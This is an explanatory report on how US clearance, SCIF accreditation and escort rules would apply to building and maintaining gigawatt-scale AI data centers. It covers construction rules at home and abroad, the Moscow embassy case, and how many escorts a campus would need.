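# Cleared Workers, Escorts and Contractor Maintenance at Large Secure Computing Sites

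## What a clearance is, and who works at a gigawatt data center

Governments restrict both who may learn their secrets and where those secrets may be held. In the United States, a security clearance is the government's decision that a person is eligible for classified information up to a stated level. Accreditation is an official's decision that a room, a building or a whole site meets a physical and technical standard and may hold classified material. Both sets of rules apply to a computing site that processes classified data and to everyone who has to enter it, including electricians, cooling engineers, guards and the equipment makers' technicians as well as the analysts who use the machines. Some of these people hold clearances, and others work under escort, meaning that a cleared person watches them while they are inside.

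Until recently, the largest cloud companies' data centers drew a few hundred megawatts at most (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*). The AI campuses now under construction will draw a gigawatt or more, as much as nearly a million homes, and each takes thousands of people to build. Some security researchers want these campuses protected almost as well as intelligence agencies. Whether there are enough cleared workers for that depends on whom the clearance rules would cover, at what stage of the work and in which rooms.

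### Clearances, access and accredited rooms

US classified information has three levels, based on the harm a leak could do. eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions*, the glossary of the federal rule for contractors who handle classified information, defines Confidential by damage to national security, Secret by serious damage and Top Secret by "exceptionally grave damage". The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also grant their own authorizations, L and the higher-level Q.

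The Director of National Intelligence runs formal systems that further control access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which concerns or derives from intelligence sources, methods and analysis. A place accredited for storing, discussing or processing SCI is a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Under *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote for US intelligence agencies, planning for a SCIF starts with sponsorship by a government accrediting official. The official reviews the design concept, the construction security plan and the final design before work begins, and grants the accreditation at the end.

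A company therefore cannot simply decide to have a SCIF. Buying a prefabricated one is also risky, because ODNI's *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the detailed building manual that goes with the standard, warns that manufacturers' claims about ready-to-accredit containers and modular rooms may not be accurate. A SCIF can be an entire building or an area within a larger one, and ODNI's *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist* has a box for each. Accreditation also covers a particular use. Some SCIFs may keep SCI in the open, some must lock it in approved containers, and in others people may handle or discuss it but not store it. A data hall would most likely need approval for open storage, since its drives hold the data even when no one is at work.

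People and companies can hold several statuses that are easy to confuse. Suppose an electrician is a lawful permanent resident and works for a subcontractor that pulls cable in data halls. She is a US person under the SCIF construction rules, which define the term to include citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected individuals under immigration law. She did not need a trustworthiness investigation to get this status, and it does not give her access to classified documents. It does allow her to help build a SCIF inside the United States, with extra precautions because she is not a citizen. The term can be confusing because she counts as a foreign national on the pre-construction checklist, and in the contractor rule "U.S. person" can also mean a corporation.

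Now the electrician's employer takes on classified work and obtains a facility clearance. Despite its name, this clearance belongs to the company. It is a finding that the company is eligible for classified information up to a certain level. It does not clear the electrician, and according to eCFR, a favorable decision about a company "does not convey authority to store classified information."

Suppose an electrician becomes a citizen and, after a background investigation, receives a Secret clearance. The clearance makes her eligible for Secret information, but before she can see any, she must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and someone who already holds the information must decide that she needs it for her task. This second condition is called need-to-know. If she only wires power panels in empty halls, she could hold a clearance for years without seeing any classified information. For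 non-citizens, the rule provides a narrower permission, the limited access authorization, which goes no higher than Secret and covers only what their regular duties require.

In ordinary use, access means permission to see particular classified information. The contractor rule defines it more broadly, as the "ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". The difference matters for the trades because an uncleared electrician left alone with a screen showing classified information has access under the rule, even if nobody permitted it and she read none of it. This is why so much of the security effort goes into walls, locked cabinets and escorts.

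Even a Top Secret clearance would not let the electrician walk freely around a working SCIF. She must also be SCI-indoctrinated, meaning cleared, approved and formally briefed for SCI, and a SCIF may contain rooms that require further briefings. ODNI describes one type of compartmented area in which everyone with unfettered access must have a formal briefing on every compartment in the room. A visitor without those briefings may enter only after staff have put the material out of sight, and a fully briefed person must watch the visitor constantly. An electrician sent to fix a tripped breaker there would therefore need either the briefings or a constant escort, even if she were a citizen with a Top Secret clearance and her employer had a facility clearance.

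### Whether the rules reach commercial AI

A commercial AI campus does not come under these rules merely because its contents are valuable. The SCIF standard applies to the intelligence agencies, and only government officials with written authority can classify information. An AI company most wants to protect its model weights, the very large tables of numbers that training produces and that make up a working model. Weights that a company trains for its own purposes and keeps on its own servers are not classified by default. They are also not controlled unclassified information, a lesser federal category, because the definition in the eCFR excludes information that a private organization holds in its own systems and that neither came from the government nor was produced for it.

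The federal rules on classified information do not require a commercial AI campus to be accredited, and no US statute appears to single out such campuses for accreditation. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, found no security standard made specifically for AI data centers. However, a company that contracts to run classified government work on its machines must follow the classified-information rules for that work and get approval for the places that hold it.

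The people who propose stricter standards worry chiefly about theft and sabotage. Frontier weights take hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and labor to produce, according to IAPS, and a thief can easily use them. In *Security*, a talk to AI researchers, Thiergart (2025) added that a thief can also strip out the developer's safety training. Sabotage may be the greater danger in the long run. Thiergart expects the incentive for it to rise steeply once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, because a developer who loses weeks at that point might never catch up. IAPS also argues that private firms are likely to spend too little on preventing breaches because they do not bear the full cost to society. It adds that security features are simpler and cheaper to build in at the start than to retrofit, so the question of stricter standards reaches the builders before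 the operators.

SCIF rules fit this problem only in part. They guard against people who see papers, overhear conversations or break in, and against signals that leak from equipment. A worker who walks past a server rack can't memorize terabytes of weights. An algorithmic secret may be only a few lines of code, as Thiergart pointed out, but such secrets presumably pass through researchers' offices and laptops more than through the electrical room. An attacker could, however, get an electrician to install something, and IAPS lists cables, cooling and power systems among the equipment an adversary might tamper with before installation. Even accreditation would not guarantee security. IAPS concedes that foreign actors frequently breach high-security government systems.

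Much of this debate uses five security levels for AI model weights proposed by RAND, a research organization. SL1 means protection against amateurs. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders. SL5, the highest, is for a developer that is the priority target of a nation-state's cyber effort. SL5 is a proposed goal that has no legal force, and no official accredits sites to it. Thiergart co-leads a group of around 40 people that wants US laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years. She estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3. She also considers US clearance procedures too slow for the industry.

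### The workforce, from foundations to operation

Construction takes by far the most people. Scripps News' *Interactive* lists five trades that data centers rely on and that also build homes and offices: carpenters, electricians, heavy equipment operators, concrete workers and general laborers. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026), also mentions plumbers and heating and cooling specialists. Commissioning crews arrive as the buildings near completion. They run the power, cooling and control systems under load and fix what fails before the operator takes over, so they work in finished rooms, sometimes close to live computers.

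The permanent staff is much smaller. Estimates in Hindustan Times' *What it’s like to work in one of America’s data centers* range from a few dozen to a few hundred employees for one data center. The article follows a lead engineer at a million-square-foot site in Ashburn, Virginia, who walks 30,000 steps a day, sniffing for overheated equipment and feeling tubes for cracks. He works alongside other engineers, security guards, technicians who look after customers' cabling, and supply-chain officers who source materials. West's list of operating jobs also includes network operators and cybersecurity staff.

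Other people who matter for security may not work for the operator. Vendor technicians work for an equipment maker or a service contractor and visit to install, diagnose or repair particular machines. Remote support engineers log in from elsewhere to read error logs or change settings, and some will have powers over security functions that make them what the contractor rule calls "privileged users". A fence does not restrict their access, or that of the AI company's own researchers, who also mostly use the machines from a distance. Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to get the researchers to move to the desert beside the data center, and she informally estimated that an extremely high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens.

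Operators publish overall job numbers. Meta (2026) gives the most convenient ones, for a campus in Lebanon, Indiana, with a planned capacity of exactly one gigawatt. Crusoe and Lancium (2026), a data center developer and an energy company, announced a one-gigawatt campus in Childress, Texas. The table adds two sites from Skinner's survey and one from Goldman's report.

| Campus | Planned power | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Source |
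|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Lebanon, Indiana | 1 GW | more than 4,000 at peak | about 300 | Meta |
| Crusoe and Lancium, Childress, Texas | 1 GW | "thousands" | more than 100 | Crusoe and Lancium |
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | not given | more than 4,000 at peak | more than 300 | Skinner |
| Microsoft, Pecos, Texas | 2 GW | more than 6,000 at peak | "hundreds" | Skinner |
| Stargate, Doña Ana County, New Mexico | not given | 2,500 over three years | 800 | Goldman |

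The staffing figures for the campus in Abilene, Texas, do not fit into a single table row. Crusoe is building the campus for Oracle and OpenAI as the first site of Stargate, their joint program of AI data centers. Goldman reported a crew of 6,400 in September 2025, and Cheddar reported more than 6,000 workers commuting there each day. For permanent jobs, an article that Advisor Perspectives (2025) carried in January 2025 gave 57 in its headline, Construction Owners later gave about 300, and BNN Bloomberg (2025) quoted Oracle's forecast of nearly 1,700. Oracle's forecast also counted a nearby expansion, which explains some of the gap between these figures but surely not all of it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has since dropped its plan to enlarge the site to 2.1 gigawatts, while Microsoft has partnered with Crusoe for the adjacent 900 megawatts.

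These numbers should be read with some caution. Employment is one of the industry's strongest selling points with local communities, as Skinner observes, and Meta and Crusoe do not explain whether their permanent jobs include contract guards or vendors' resident technicians. A peak headcount also understates the total number of people who enter the site, because people quit and the concrete workers have mostly left by the time the cable crews arrive. The number of clearances and background checks depends on that total, which none of the companies gives.

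Abilene also shows that the stages overlap. According to Data Center Dynamics, Crusoe began work in June 2024 on two buildings totaling over 200 megawatts, and a second phase of six more brings the campus to 1.2 gigawatts. OpenAI was already running early training and inference workloads on the campus in the summer of 2025, soon after Oracle delivered the first racks. McNevin's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* reports that the first two buildings were already operating when Crusoe topped out the eighth, so thousands of construction workers shared a campus with working AI systems. At such a site, a rule that applied "after construction" would have had no clear starting date, and any boundary between builders and operators would have had to run between buildings.

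### An example campus

The published figures are too uneven to carry a calculation directly, so it helps to fix one hypothetical campus. All of its numbers are assumptions:

- One gigawatt of power in eight equal buildings. Two open first, while crews are still at work on the other six.
- 5,000 construction workers at peak.
- 300 permanent staff.
- 400,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that do the AI computation, or 50,000 in each building.

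The construction figure lies between Meta's figure of about 4,000 and the more than 6,000 at Abilene. It could be too high for a campus built slowly. In a policy proposal that Advisor Perspectives described, OpenAI expected a five-gigawatt campus to create 14,000 construction jobs, or 2,800 per gigawatt. The permanent staff figure is based on Meta's figure for Lebanon, and the real number could be a third of that or several times as large.

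Two sources provide a rough check on the number of accelerators. Cheddar reports about 60,000 Nvidia chips for each of Abilene's eight buildings, or 480,000 in all, on about 900 megawatts. Built In's *OpenAI, Oracle Add 4.5 GW to Stargate AI Data Center Buildout* gives over two million chips for more than five gigawatts of Stargate capacity, or roughly 400,000 per gigawatt. Some published figures are much larger, such as Epoch AI's 4.2 million "H100-equivalents" for a two-gigawatt site in Shackelford County, Texas, but these measure computing power relative to an older chip, not the number of devices a technician might have to replace. With about 400,000 chips at 72 to a rack, as in Abilene, the example campus has about 5,600 racks.

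A permanent staff of 300 also puts few people on site at any one time. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If all 300 worked in such posts, about 70 would be on site at any given hour, or roughly nine per building, including some guards.

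## Who may build a secure facility

Uncleared workers may build a SCIF inside the United States, though people often assume otherwise. A citizen, or a permanent resident like the electrician described earlier, may pour the foundations, pull the cable and paint the walls without a clearance. The example campus therefore does not have to find as many as 5,000 cleared electricians, pipefitters and laborers before it holds any classified information. Builders need clearances, or cleared people to watch them, mainly when the site is overseas or when they have to enter a SCIF that is already in use.

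### The rules inside the United States

ODNI's 2010 standard, ICS 705-1, implements Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), a short policy from May of that year. Its accompanying manual, now in version 1.5.1, is *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a part of ODNI.

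The accrediting official must approve the construction security plan before anyone awards the construction contract, so a developer who hires a builder before looking for a government sponsor has the order wrong. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a slide deck from the engineering firm AECOM, puts the risk assessment, the start of the plan and the official's approval of the concept ahead of the request for proposals. The plan headings it lists include neighboring spaces, control of drawings, procurement and storage of materials, construction workers and site security. ODNI leaves the format and content of the plan to the accrediting official, so plans for similar halls could treat workers quite differently.

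A site security manager writes the plan in consultation with the official and carries it out. The manager is the official's single point of contact on security, inspects the site periodically and must report any violation within three business days. Someone on site may do this as an extra duty on a small project, but on a gigawatt campus it would surely be a full-time job, probably with a staff. The center specifies no clearance level for the manager in its chapter on ordinary SCIF construction, but the manager of a project on an embassy compound must hold a Top Secret clearance.

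The plan also covers access to the construction site. ODNI requires access control but doesn't prescribe the methods. The center suggests checking identities, searching people at random as they enter and leave, posting signs that list banned items such as cameras and firearms, putting up barriers and inspecting vehicles. These measures don't include background investigations. The general rules for US sites don't require criminal-record checks, though a manager could write them into the plan and might well do so on a site with thousands of workers.

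The two texts differ on citizenship. In 2010 ODNI wrote that design and construction "shall be performed by U.S. companies using U.S. persons". In 2021 the center wrote that the work "should be performed by U.S. companies using U.S. citizens to reduce risk", but added that US companies may use US persons. In documents of this kind, "shall" normally marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so the later text adds a preference for citizens without changing the minimum. The electrician with permanent residence can still work on the hall. However, her employer may have more trouble convincing an accrediting official, who can now point to a written preference, and a cautious contractor may advertise only for citizens.

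The plan must record the extra precautions for non-citizens, which the rules call mitigations, but neither text lists any. An official might, for example, keep non-citizens away while a crew closes up the walls, or have a citizen inspect their work.

It is less clear whether an agency may use someone who is not a US person, such as an engineer whom a foreign cooling company sends on a temporary work visa. The sentence on mitigations refers to "non-U.S. citizens" in general, and a generous official might read it as covering her. But the sentence before it limits the work to US persons, so it seems more natural to read the mitigations as covering only US persons who are not citizens. On that reading, the agency would need a waiver to use her. ODNI allows waivers only in exceptional circumstances, and other intelligence agencies do not automatically accept a SCIF that has a waiver for an unmet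 standard.

A builder may also need a clearance to read the drawings. ODNI warns that the plans of a SCIF may be classified if the relevant classification guide calls for it, and anyone who reads them must then be cleared. More often, to judge from the slides of Brown and colleagues, the drawings are controlled unclassified information, which still requires secure servers and controlled file transfers and brings extra cost for small subcontractors who have to meet the same requirements. Brown and colleagues also advise architects to draw the details in full, so that builders can be told to follow the drawings and not to interpret ICD 705. A drywall crew then needs to know how many layers of board go on each side of the wall, but very little about the reasons for them.

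### Stricter rules overseas

The belief about cleared builders probably comes largely from overseas work, where it is partly true. The center sorts foreign sites by how likely a hostile service is to plant listening devices and how vulnerable the building is. The table compares US sites with overseas sites outside embassy compounds.

| | Inside the United States | Overseas, low or medium threat | Overseas, high or critical threat |
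|---|---|---|---|
| General construction | US companies; citizens preferred, other US persons allowed | US companies and US citizens | US companies and US citizens |
| Finish work | No clearance needed | Secret clearance | Top Secret clearance |
| Surveillance technicians | Not compulsory under the 2010 standard | Compulsory unless the contractors hold Top Secret clearances | Same, with an earlier start |
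| Guards | At the official's discretion | Compulsory | Compulsory, with cleared Americans guarding the most exposed sites |
| Share of general building stock that buyers may pick at random for the SCIF | No such limit | 35% | 25% |

Finish work means closing up walls, taping wallboard, fitting trim and painting. It matters to security because the person who closes a wall is the last to see what is inside it. The 2010 standard required a Secret clearance for all overseas finish work, but allowed an escort or another precaution instead. The manual has since raised the level to Top Secret where the threat is high.

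Construction surveillance technicians hold Top Secret clearances and are trained in both surveillance and the building trades. They watch the uncleared workers, help screen people and materials, and look for hidden devices. Cleared American guards control the entrances, screen uncleared workers and their vehicles, and inspect parts of the site at random. Local guards may also search people under the American guards' supervision.

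Even overseas, uncleared workers do much of the labor. They may install the main utilities in a new facility while surveillance technicians watch. Someone must observe the points where the lines enter the secure perimeter and the filling of any trenches. Before they start, uncleared workers give the site security manager their personal details and, where local law allows, their fingerprints. If one of them leaves the project under unusual circumstances, the manager must report it. The accrediting official may let foreign citizens do general construction on military facilities, and may accept other countermeasures in place of surveillance technicians on US bases.

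The controls on materials are nearly as strict as those on people. When buyers take wallboard or pipe from general stock, cleared US citizens choose the items at random so that a supplier cannot know which ones will end up in the SCIF. The percentage limits in the table make it hard for a supplier to guess, and they apply unless someone can inspect each item. If nobody on site can inspect a part, buyers usually order it from a US supplier and have it shipped under guard or in a tamper-evident container. If an escort loses sight of the shipment, the center treats it as compromised and the builders may not use it.

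### The embassy in Moscow

The best-known case behind these rules is the US embassy office building in Moscow. Soviet workers put up the structure under a 1972 agreement, using many concrete parts cast in Soviet plants where Americans could not watch. Construction began in 1979. American inspectors found listening devices built into the structure, and in 1985 the United States stopped the work. Officials and Congress argued for years over whether to tear the building down. The State Department then removed the top two floors and built four secure ones in their place, using cleared American workers and materials shipped from the United States. The building opened in 2000. The reconstruction cost about $240 million, several times the original building's planned cost.

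In 1987, while the building was still unfinished, Congress passed a law that continues to affect construction overseas. Construction of a SCIF on an embassy compound may not begin until the State Department has certified the project's security under that law, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's chapter on these compounds.

The U.S. embassy in Moscow is strong evidence that a hostile government should not supply the workers and concrete for a building that will hold secrets. The mistake was also hard to undo, because removing a device from a finished column is expensive and finding one does not prove that there are no others. The United States built new floors rather than rely on the old ones.

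The Moscow case is weaker evidence about uncleared American workers. The Soviet state chose the crew in Moscow and could place trained officers among them. To do the same at a site in Indiana, a foreign service would have to recruit an electrician or get its own person hired, and then get a device past whatever searches the plan provides for. That is possible, and it may not be very difficult on a site with 5,000 workers and high turnover. But we can't infer from the Moscow case how often this happens or how much a clearance would reduce the risk.

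The concrete may be the more useful lesson for an AI campus, because much of a modern data center arrives from factories as finished units, including switchgear, cooling equipment and whole racks. The detailed rules on buying, shipping and storing materials apply only to SCIFs outside the United States. A domestic construction security plan has a procurement section, but the accrediting official decides what it contains. An official worried about planted hardware might gain more from strict controls on a few hundred critical components than from clearing every construction worker.

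### A new hall on empty land

Suppose an intelligence agency sponsors the third building of the example campus as a SCIF before construction begins. If the 5,000 workers are spread evenly over the six unfinished buildings, about 830 will work on this one. Under the ordinary rules, none of the 830 needs a clearance, because there is nothing classified for them to see. They must be US persons, and their employers must be US companies.

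This still changes a good deal for a builder used to commercial jobs. The site security manager has to check the status of all 830 workers and their replacements, and record the precautions for each non-citizen group. A subcontractor who falls behind cannot bring in people on temporary visas to catch up. The other five buildings need none of this if they will not hold classified material, so the builder will want a separate gate for the third building.

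The campus's own fence may help, because the center lets an official accept lighter walls or a slower response to alarms at a site with outer layers of security, such as a fenced compound with controlled gates. This "security in depth" affects how the hall is built more than who builds it, although one way to qualify is to have a dedicated response force of US persons.

The difficulty comes near the end of construction, when crews install about 700 racks and test the power and cooling. Brown and colleagues list testing and the installation of computer equipment as steps done under interim accreditation, before the final review. If the agency keeps classified data out of the hall until that work is finished, uncleared crews can do it. If the agency starts using the first rows while installers are still adding the last ones, as OpenAI did on the Abilene campus, the installers are working in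 an operating SCIF, and the rules for the second case below apply.

Agencies and companies will feel some pressure to start early, because accreditation is slow. At a March 2026 meeting, an industry member complained that accrediting a facility still takes 12 to 18 months, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). The minutes do not show when that period begins, and part of it may well overlap with construction. But at Abilene, the first AI workloads ran about a year after construction started. At that pace, an agency could still be waiting for accreditation when a hall was otherwise ready.

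### A new hall beside one already accredited

Now suppose the first building is already an accredited SCIF full of running machines, and the agency wants a new hall built against its east wall. The new hall will share the first building's chilled-water loop and some of its power.

The 2010 standard is much stricter about construction work in an operating SCIF. Workers who enter must either hold clearances or have escorts cleared to the level of that SCIF. The center adds that on renovation projects the builders must put up barriers to separate the workers from operations and block their view. Once a barrier protects the SCIF from the construction area, ODNI accepts that escorts with SCI briefings "may not be required", which means the official may do without them but doesn't have to.

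The old east wall already separates most of the crew from the SCIF. They pour a slab, raise steel and hang wallboard outside the SCIF, and they need no more clearance than the crew on the empty lot. A few people must work on both sides of the wall to cut an opening for the pipes, connect them to the live loop and tie the new power feed into the existing room. If that work takes 30 of the 830 people, only those 30 need clearances or escorts, and only for the weeks in which they do it.

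The builders could further reduce the number of workers who must be cleared or escorted by putting up a temporary wall a few meters inside the old hall, so that the stretch of east wall they have to cut lies on the construction side. The people who put up the temporary wall must be cleared or escorted, since they start out in the live hall. The pipefitters who come after them need not be, as long as they stay on the construction side. In its overseas chapters, the center also mentions the option of removing the classified material from the SCIF before the builders come in. That works for an office where staff can lock their papers in a safe, but emptying a hall of 50,000 accelerators and their drives means shutting down the business, so a barrier will nearly always be the better choice.

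These requirements depend on where the secure boundary runs. If the agency had accredited the whole campus as a single SCIF, all 5,000 workers would enter an operating SCIF every day, and even the crew on the empty lot would need clearances, escorts or a barrier around their site.

### When officials ask for more than the minimum

The 2010 standard requires surveillance technicians only outside the United States, but contractors also recruit them for domestic work. In March 2026, IDS International's *Construction Surveillance Technician (CST)* (2026) advertised for technicians to work on secure construction in Aurora, Colorado. Their main task would be to continuously watch uncleared workers and the construction itself. They would also screen workers for banned items, inspect materials at random, check the work against the drawings and take at least 25 photographs a day.

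The project would use at most seven technicians during construction hours. Up to two could act as leads, one for "data hall operations" and the other for office construction. Applicants had to be US citizens who had completed the State Department's surveillance course or an equivalent. The posting did not list a clearance requirement, although the same job overseas requires Top Secret. That may be an oversight. The positions depended on IDS International winning the contract, so the posting is evidence of what a customer wanted, not of what happened on the site.

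The Aurora posting does, however, describe an alternative to clearing all the builders or trusting them. The unknown customer apparently expected an uncleared crew and planned to have trained people watch it. If the agency behind the example campus wanted seven technicians at each of its six unfinished buildings, it would need 42. Finding 42 technicians would be far easier than clearing 5,000 workers, but seven could hardly watch the roughly 830 workers at each building at once, and the size of the Aurora crew isn't in the posting.

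Officials can justify such measures under the rules in several ways. In the manual's chapter on ordinary construction, the center says technicians supplement site access controls "when required by the AO", the accrediting official. ODNI lets that official call for cleared American guards when the threat warrants it. The center also warns that a US site may need additional countermeasures if countries with strong technical intelligence services have diplomatic offices nearby. An AI campus that foreign intelligence services are known to want to enter would be an obvious candidate for such measures, wherever it was located.

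This discretion is limited, because an agency needs a waiver to exceed a standard, just as it does when it cannot meet one. The request must name the standard, document the risk that justifies exceeding it and estimate how long the waiver will be needed. The head of the intelligence agency, or a designee, must approve the request. ODNI wants SCIFs to be uniform enough for agencies to share, and presumably does not want each official to add more expensive requirements.

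It is debatable whether requiring technicians at a US site exceeds the standard. The 2010 text suggests that it does, since the text requires them only at overseas sites, but the 2021 manual suggests that the accrediting official can simply ask for them. An order that every worker on a US site hold a Secret clearance, which many people believe is the normal rule, would be harder to fit within the official's ordinary powers and would probably need the waiver.

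A customer can also require cleared workers through the contract. Besides the intelligence agencies' rules, Brown and colleagues point project teams to Defense Department manuals and the directives of individual agencies. Any of these could require cleared tradespeople, and so could a worried private developer. The price would then depend on how many cleared electricians were available.

### Whether the rules are about to change

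ODNI has been preparing to revise these documents, but published accounts disagree on how far it has got. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), an October 2025 client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, says ODNI had already updated ICD 705 that year. It calls the update the largest change to SCIF standards since 2010, with heavier shielding against radio signals and new measures against the faint emissions that leak from electronic equipment.

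Later sources make this look premature. Brown and colleagues, speaking in March 2026, still used version 1.5.1 of the manual. They traced the deadlines to an ODNI memo of January 15, 2025, which ended the practice of reaccrediting old SCIFs under old standards. Agencies had until the end of 2025 to identify the upgrades their SCIFs needed and until the end of 2028 to complete them. Stolley and colleagues may have mistaken that memo, or a draft of the coming standard, for the revision.

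On May 4, 2026, the center issued a memo withdrawing part of that timetable, the requirement for upgrade plans, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026). Version 1.5.1 remained in force, and a revised version was coming. Cushman & Wakefield advises against waiting, but it is a property firm that earns money when contractors build secure space, so that advice deserves some skepticism. Its account of which version is in force agrees with the AECOM slides.

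Nobody outside the government seems to know when the revision will appear. At the March 2026 meeting an industry member said he expected the new ICS 705-1 "in Q1". He could have meant the calendar quarter, which had only two weeks left, or the first quarter of the next federal fiscal year, which began in October 2026. No successor to version 1.5.1 appears to have been published by early October. The directive's one earlier amendment, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, only recorded the center's new role.

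These accounts concern walls, shielding, equipment and deadlines, and none mentions a change in who may build a SCIF. Until a new text appears, the safest assumption is that uncleared US persons will still be allowed to do the work in the United States. The revision could still affect the supply of cleared workers. Stolley and colleagues expect that many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild to meet the shielding requirements. Work inside an accredited SCIF requires cleared or escorted tradespeople, unless the owner first empties the space or walls it off. If hundreds of owners order such work in the same few years, they will compete with any AI campus for the same electricians and escorts. The government may not know how much of this work there is. A provision described in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 119-51* would require the Director of National Intelligence to estimate the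 cost of bringing every intelligence agency's SCIFs into line with ICD 705.

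## What an escort can and cannot do

An uncleared electrician may work in an operating SCIF if a cleared escort keeps her in view until she leaves. This arrangement is attractive to the owner of a large site because one escort can bring in a different crew every day, while a clearance covers only one person. Whether escorts can substitute for clearances depends on how many escorts the site would need and what an escort can notice and prevent.

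An escort is responsible for particular people and has to keep them away from classified information and anything else they shouldn't touch. Escorts are easy to confuse with other people who watch workers. A guard controls a door or a fence and usually doesn't follow anyone inside. A construction surveillance technician, like those wanted in Aurora, watches a whole work site. A technical supervisor judges whether someone has done a job correctly. One person can fill several of these roles, but an owner who wants the work checked can't assume the escort knows how to check it.

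### The rules in an operating SCIF

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's manual, in its chapter on running a SCIF, requires cleared people to escort uncleared people at all times and keep them under observation. It makes no exception for workers whom the staff have known for years. A separate chapter, on officers from allied countries, treats a person as unescorted when no SCI-indoctrinated US person has a line of sight to them. That definition formally belongs to that chapter, but it is a sensible reading of the general rule too. It would be quite demanding in a data hall, since an escort standing in one aisle can't see a technician behind the next row of racks.

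The SCIF's security officer must brief escorts before they start. Staff use lights, signs or another signal to tell occupants that an uncleared person is in the room. The escort must also keep the worker from accidentally seeing classified information, which in an office means blank screens and locked drawers. A data hall has little to read, so the precautions there would probably concern consoles, unlocked racks and loose drives. Staff may also search visitors and their belongings for banned items on the way in and classified material on the way out.

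The site logs each visitor's name, organization, citizenship, purpose and contact, along with the date and time, and keeps the log for two years. Staff usually verify a technician's clearance through an intelligence database called Scattered Castles. If they can't, they may still let him in under escort, but nobody may show him classified information or discuss it with him until they have verified his clearance. Firefighters and paramedics don't have to wait for logging or clearance checks. Staff escort them as far as is practical, and anyone who saw classified information signs a statement about it when feasible.

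The center sets no ratio of escorts to workers, and the security officer decides case by case. The general rule also doesn't require an escort to understand the work, so under that rule someone qualified to watch a painter is also qualified to watch an engineer reprogramming a cooling controller.

A stricter rule covers people who install or service unclassified telecommunications equipment that supports a SCIF, whether the equipment is inside the SCIF or in a controlled area nearby. If these people lack the right clearance and access, SCI-indoctrinated Americans who are "technically knowledgeable" must escort and monitor them the whole time they are in the SCIF. Escorts presumably need this knowledge because a small change to a telephone's settings can turn it into a microphone, and a layperson watching would see nothing odd. The same could be said of network switches, power controllers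 and most other modern equipment that runs software. The rule doesn't cover all of these, but a site could write a similar requirement into its operating procedures, which the accrediting official approves.

Even with these rules, the center prefers SCI-indoctrinated maintenance staff wherever possible. When the alarm system reports a fault, a technician must start the repair within four hours, and any technician without both a Top Secret clearance and SCI indoctrination needs an escort. A site that relies on outside technicians therefore needs escorts available at night and on weekends.

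### How many escorts a site needs

The number of escorts on duty equals the number of uncleared workers present divided by the number of workers each escort may watch, rounded up. As with any post filled around the clock, each escort on duty requires at least 4.2 people on the payroll (168 hours ÷ 40). So, for a site that operates at all hours:

- Escorts on duty = uncleared workers present ÷ workers per escort
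- Escorts on the payroll = escorts on duty × 4.2

If 60 uncleared workers are in the example campus's secure halls at any given time, and the security officer allows three per escort, the site needs 20 escorts on duty. That requires 84 on the payroll before leave and training, or about 99 if those take up 15% of paid hours. The whole campus has only 300 permanent staff, so even 84 escorts would be a large addition.

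The ratio makes a big difference. For the same 60 workers:

| Workers per escort | Escorts on duty | Escorts on the payroll, before leave and training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 252 |
| 2 | 30 | 126 |
| 3 | 20 | 84 |
| 5 | 12 | 51 |
| 10 | 6 | 26 |

Reducing the ratio from ten workers per escort to five requires 25 more escorts, and reducing it from three to two requires another 42. One-to-one escorting takes almost as many people as the campus employs in total.

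One-to-one escorting also saves no clearances if the same workers come every week. Keeping 60 workers in the halls at all hours takes 252 workers on 40-hour weeks, and escorting them one-to-one takes 252 cleared escorts. With one escort for every three workers, escorting a regular crew cuts the number of clearances by two-thirds. Escorting saves far more when the visitors keep changing. If 1,000 different technicians each come for a day or two during a year, the owner can clear a few dozen escorts who work there year-round instead of all 1,000 technicians.

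The formula gives a minimum, because it assumes that workers can be divided into full groups. If the 60 work in pairs in 30 separate rooms, the site needs 30 escorts on duty and 126 on the payroll, even if the security officer allows three workers per escort. A ratio of ten to one is realistic only when ten people do simple work in one open space. Escorts also need breaks, and unless someone relieves them, their workers must stop and leave.

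Short jobs in a single daytime shift need far fewer escorts. In the earlier example, the 30 people who connect the new hall to the old one would need ten escorts at three to one, with no multiplier, for the few weeks of the job. Once the campus is running, the number of uncleared workers will depend heavily on how often accelerators need repair and who repairs them.

### The argument for escorting

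The argument that an escort can make an uncleared worker safe assumes that the escort sees what the worker does, understands it well enough to recognize something harmful, and can stop it before it does damage. The worker's intentions matter much less if all three assumptions are true, but if any one is false, the site is trusting someone nobody has investigated.

A clearance doesn't directly support any of these premises. It is evidence that the escort won't help the worker steal something, which matters a great deal, but background investigators don't test whether an escort can read a wiring diagram. The general rule requires evidence of the escort's loyalty but not of the competence that the argument also depends on.

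How competent an escort must be depends on the job and the harm they are there to prevent. An escort can keep a painter from reading a document by knowing where the documents are and standing in the right place. An electrician who wants to hide a device in a power panel is harder to catch, because the escort has to know what belongs in the panel. When a technician plugs in a laptop to update a cooling unit's firmware (its built-in software), the escort can watch the whole update without learning whether it is genuine. A malicious update may run for weeks before anything looks wrong.

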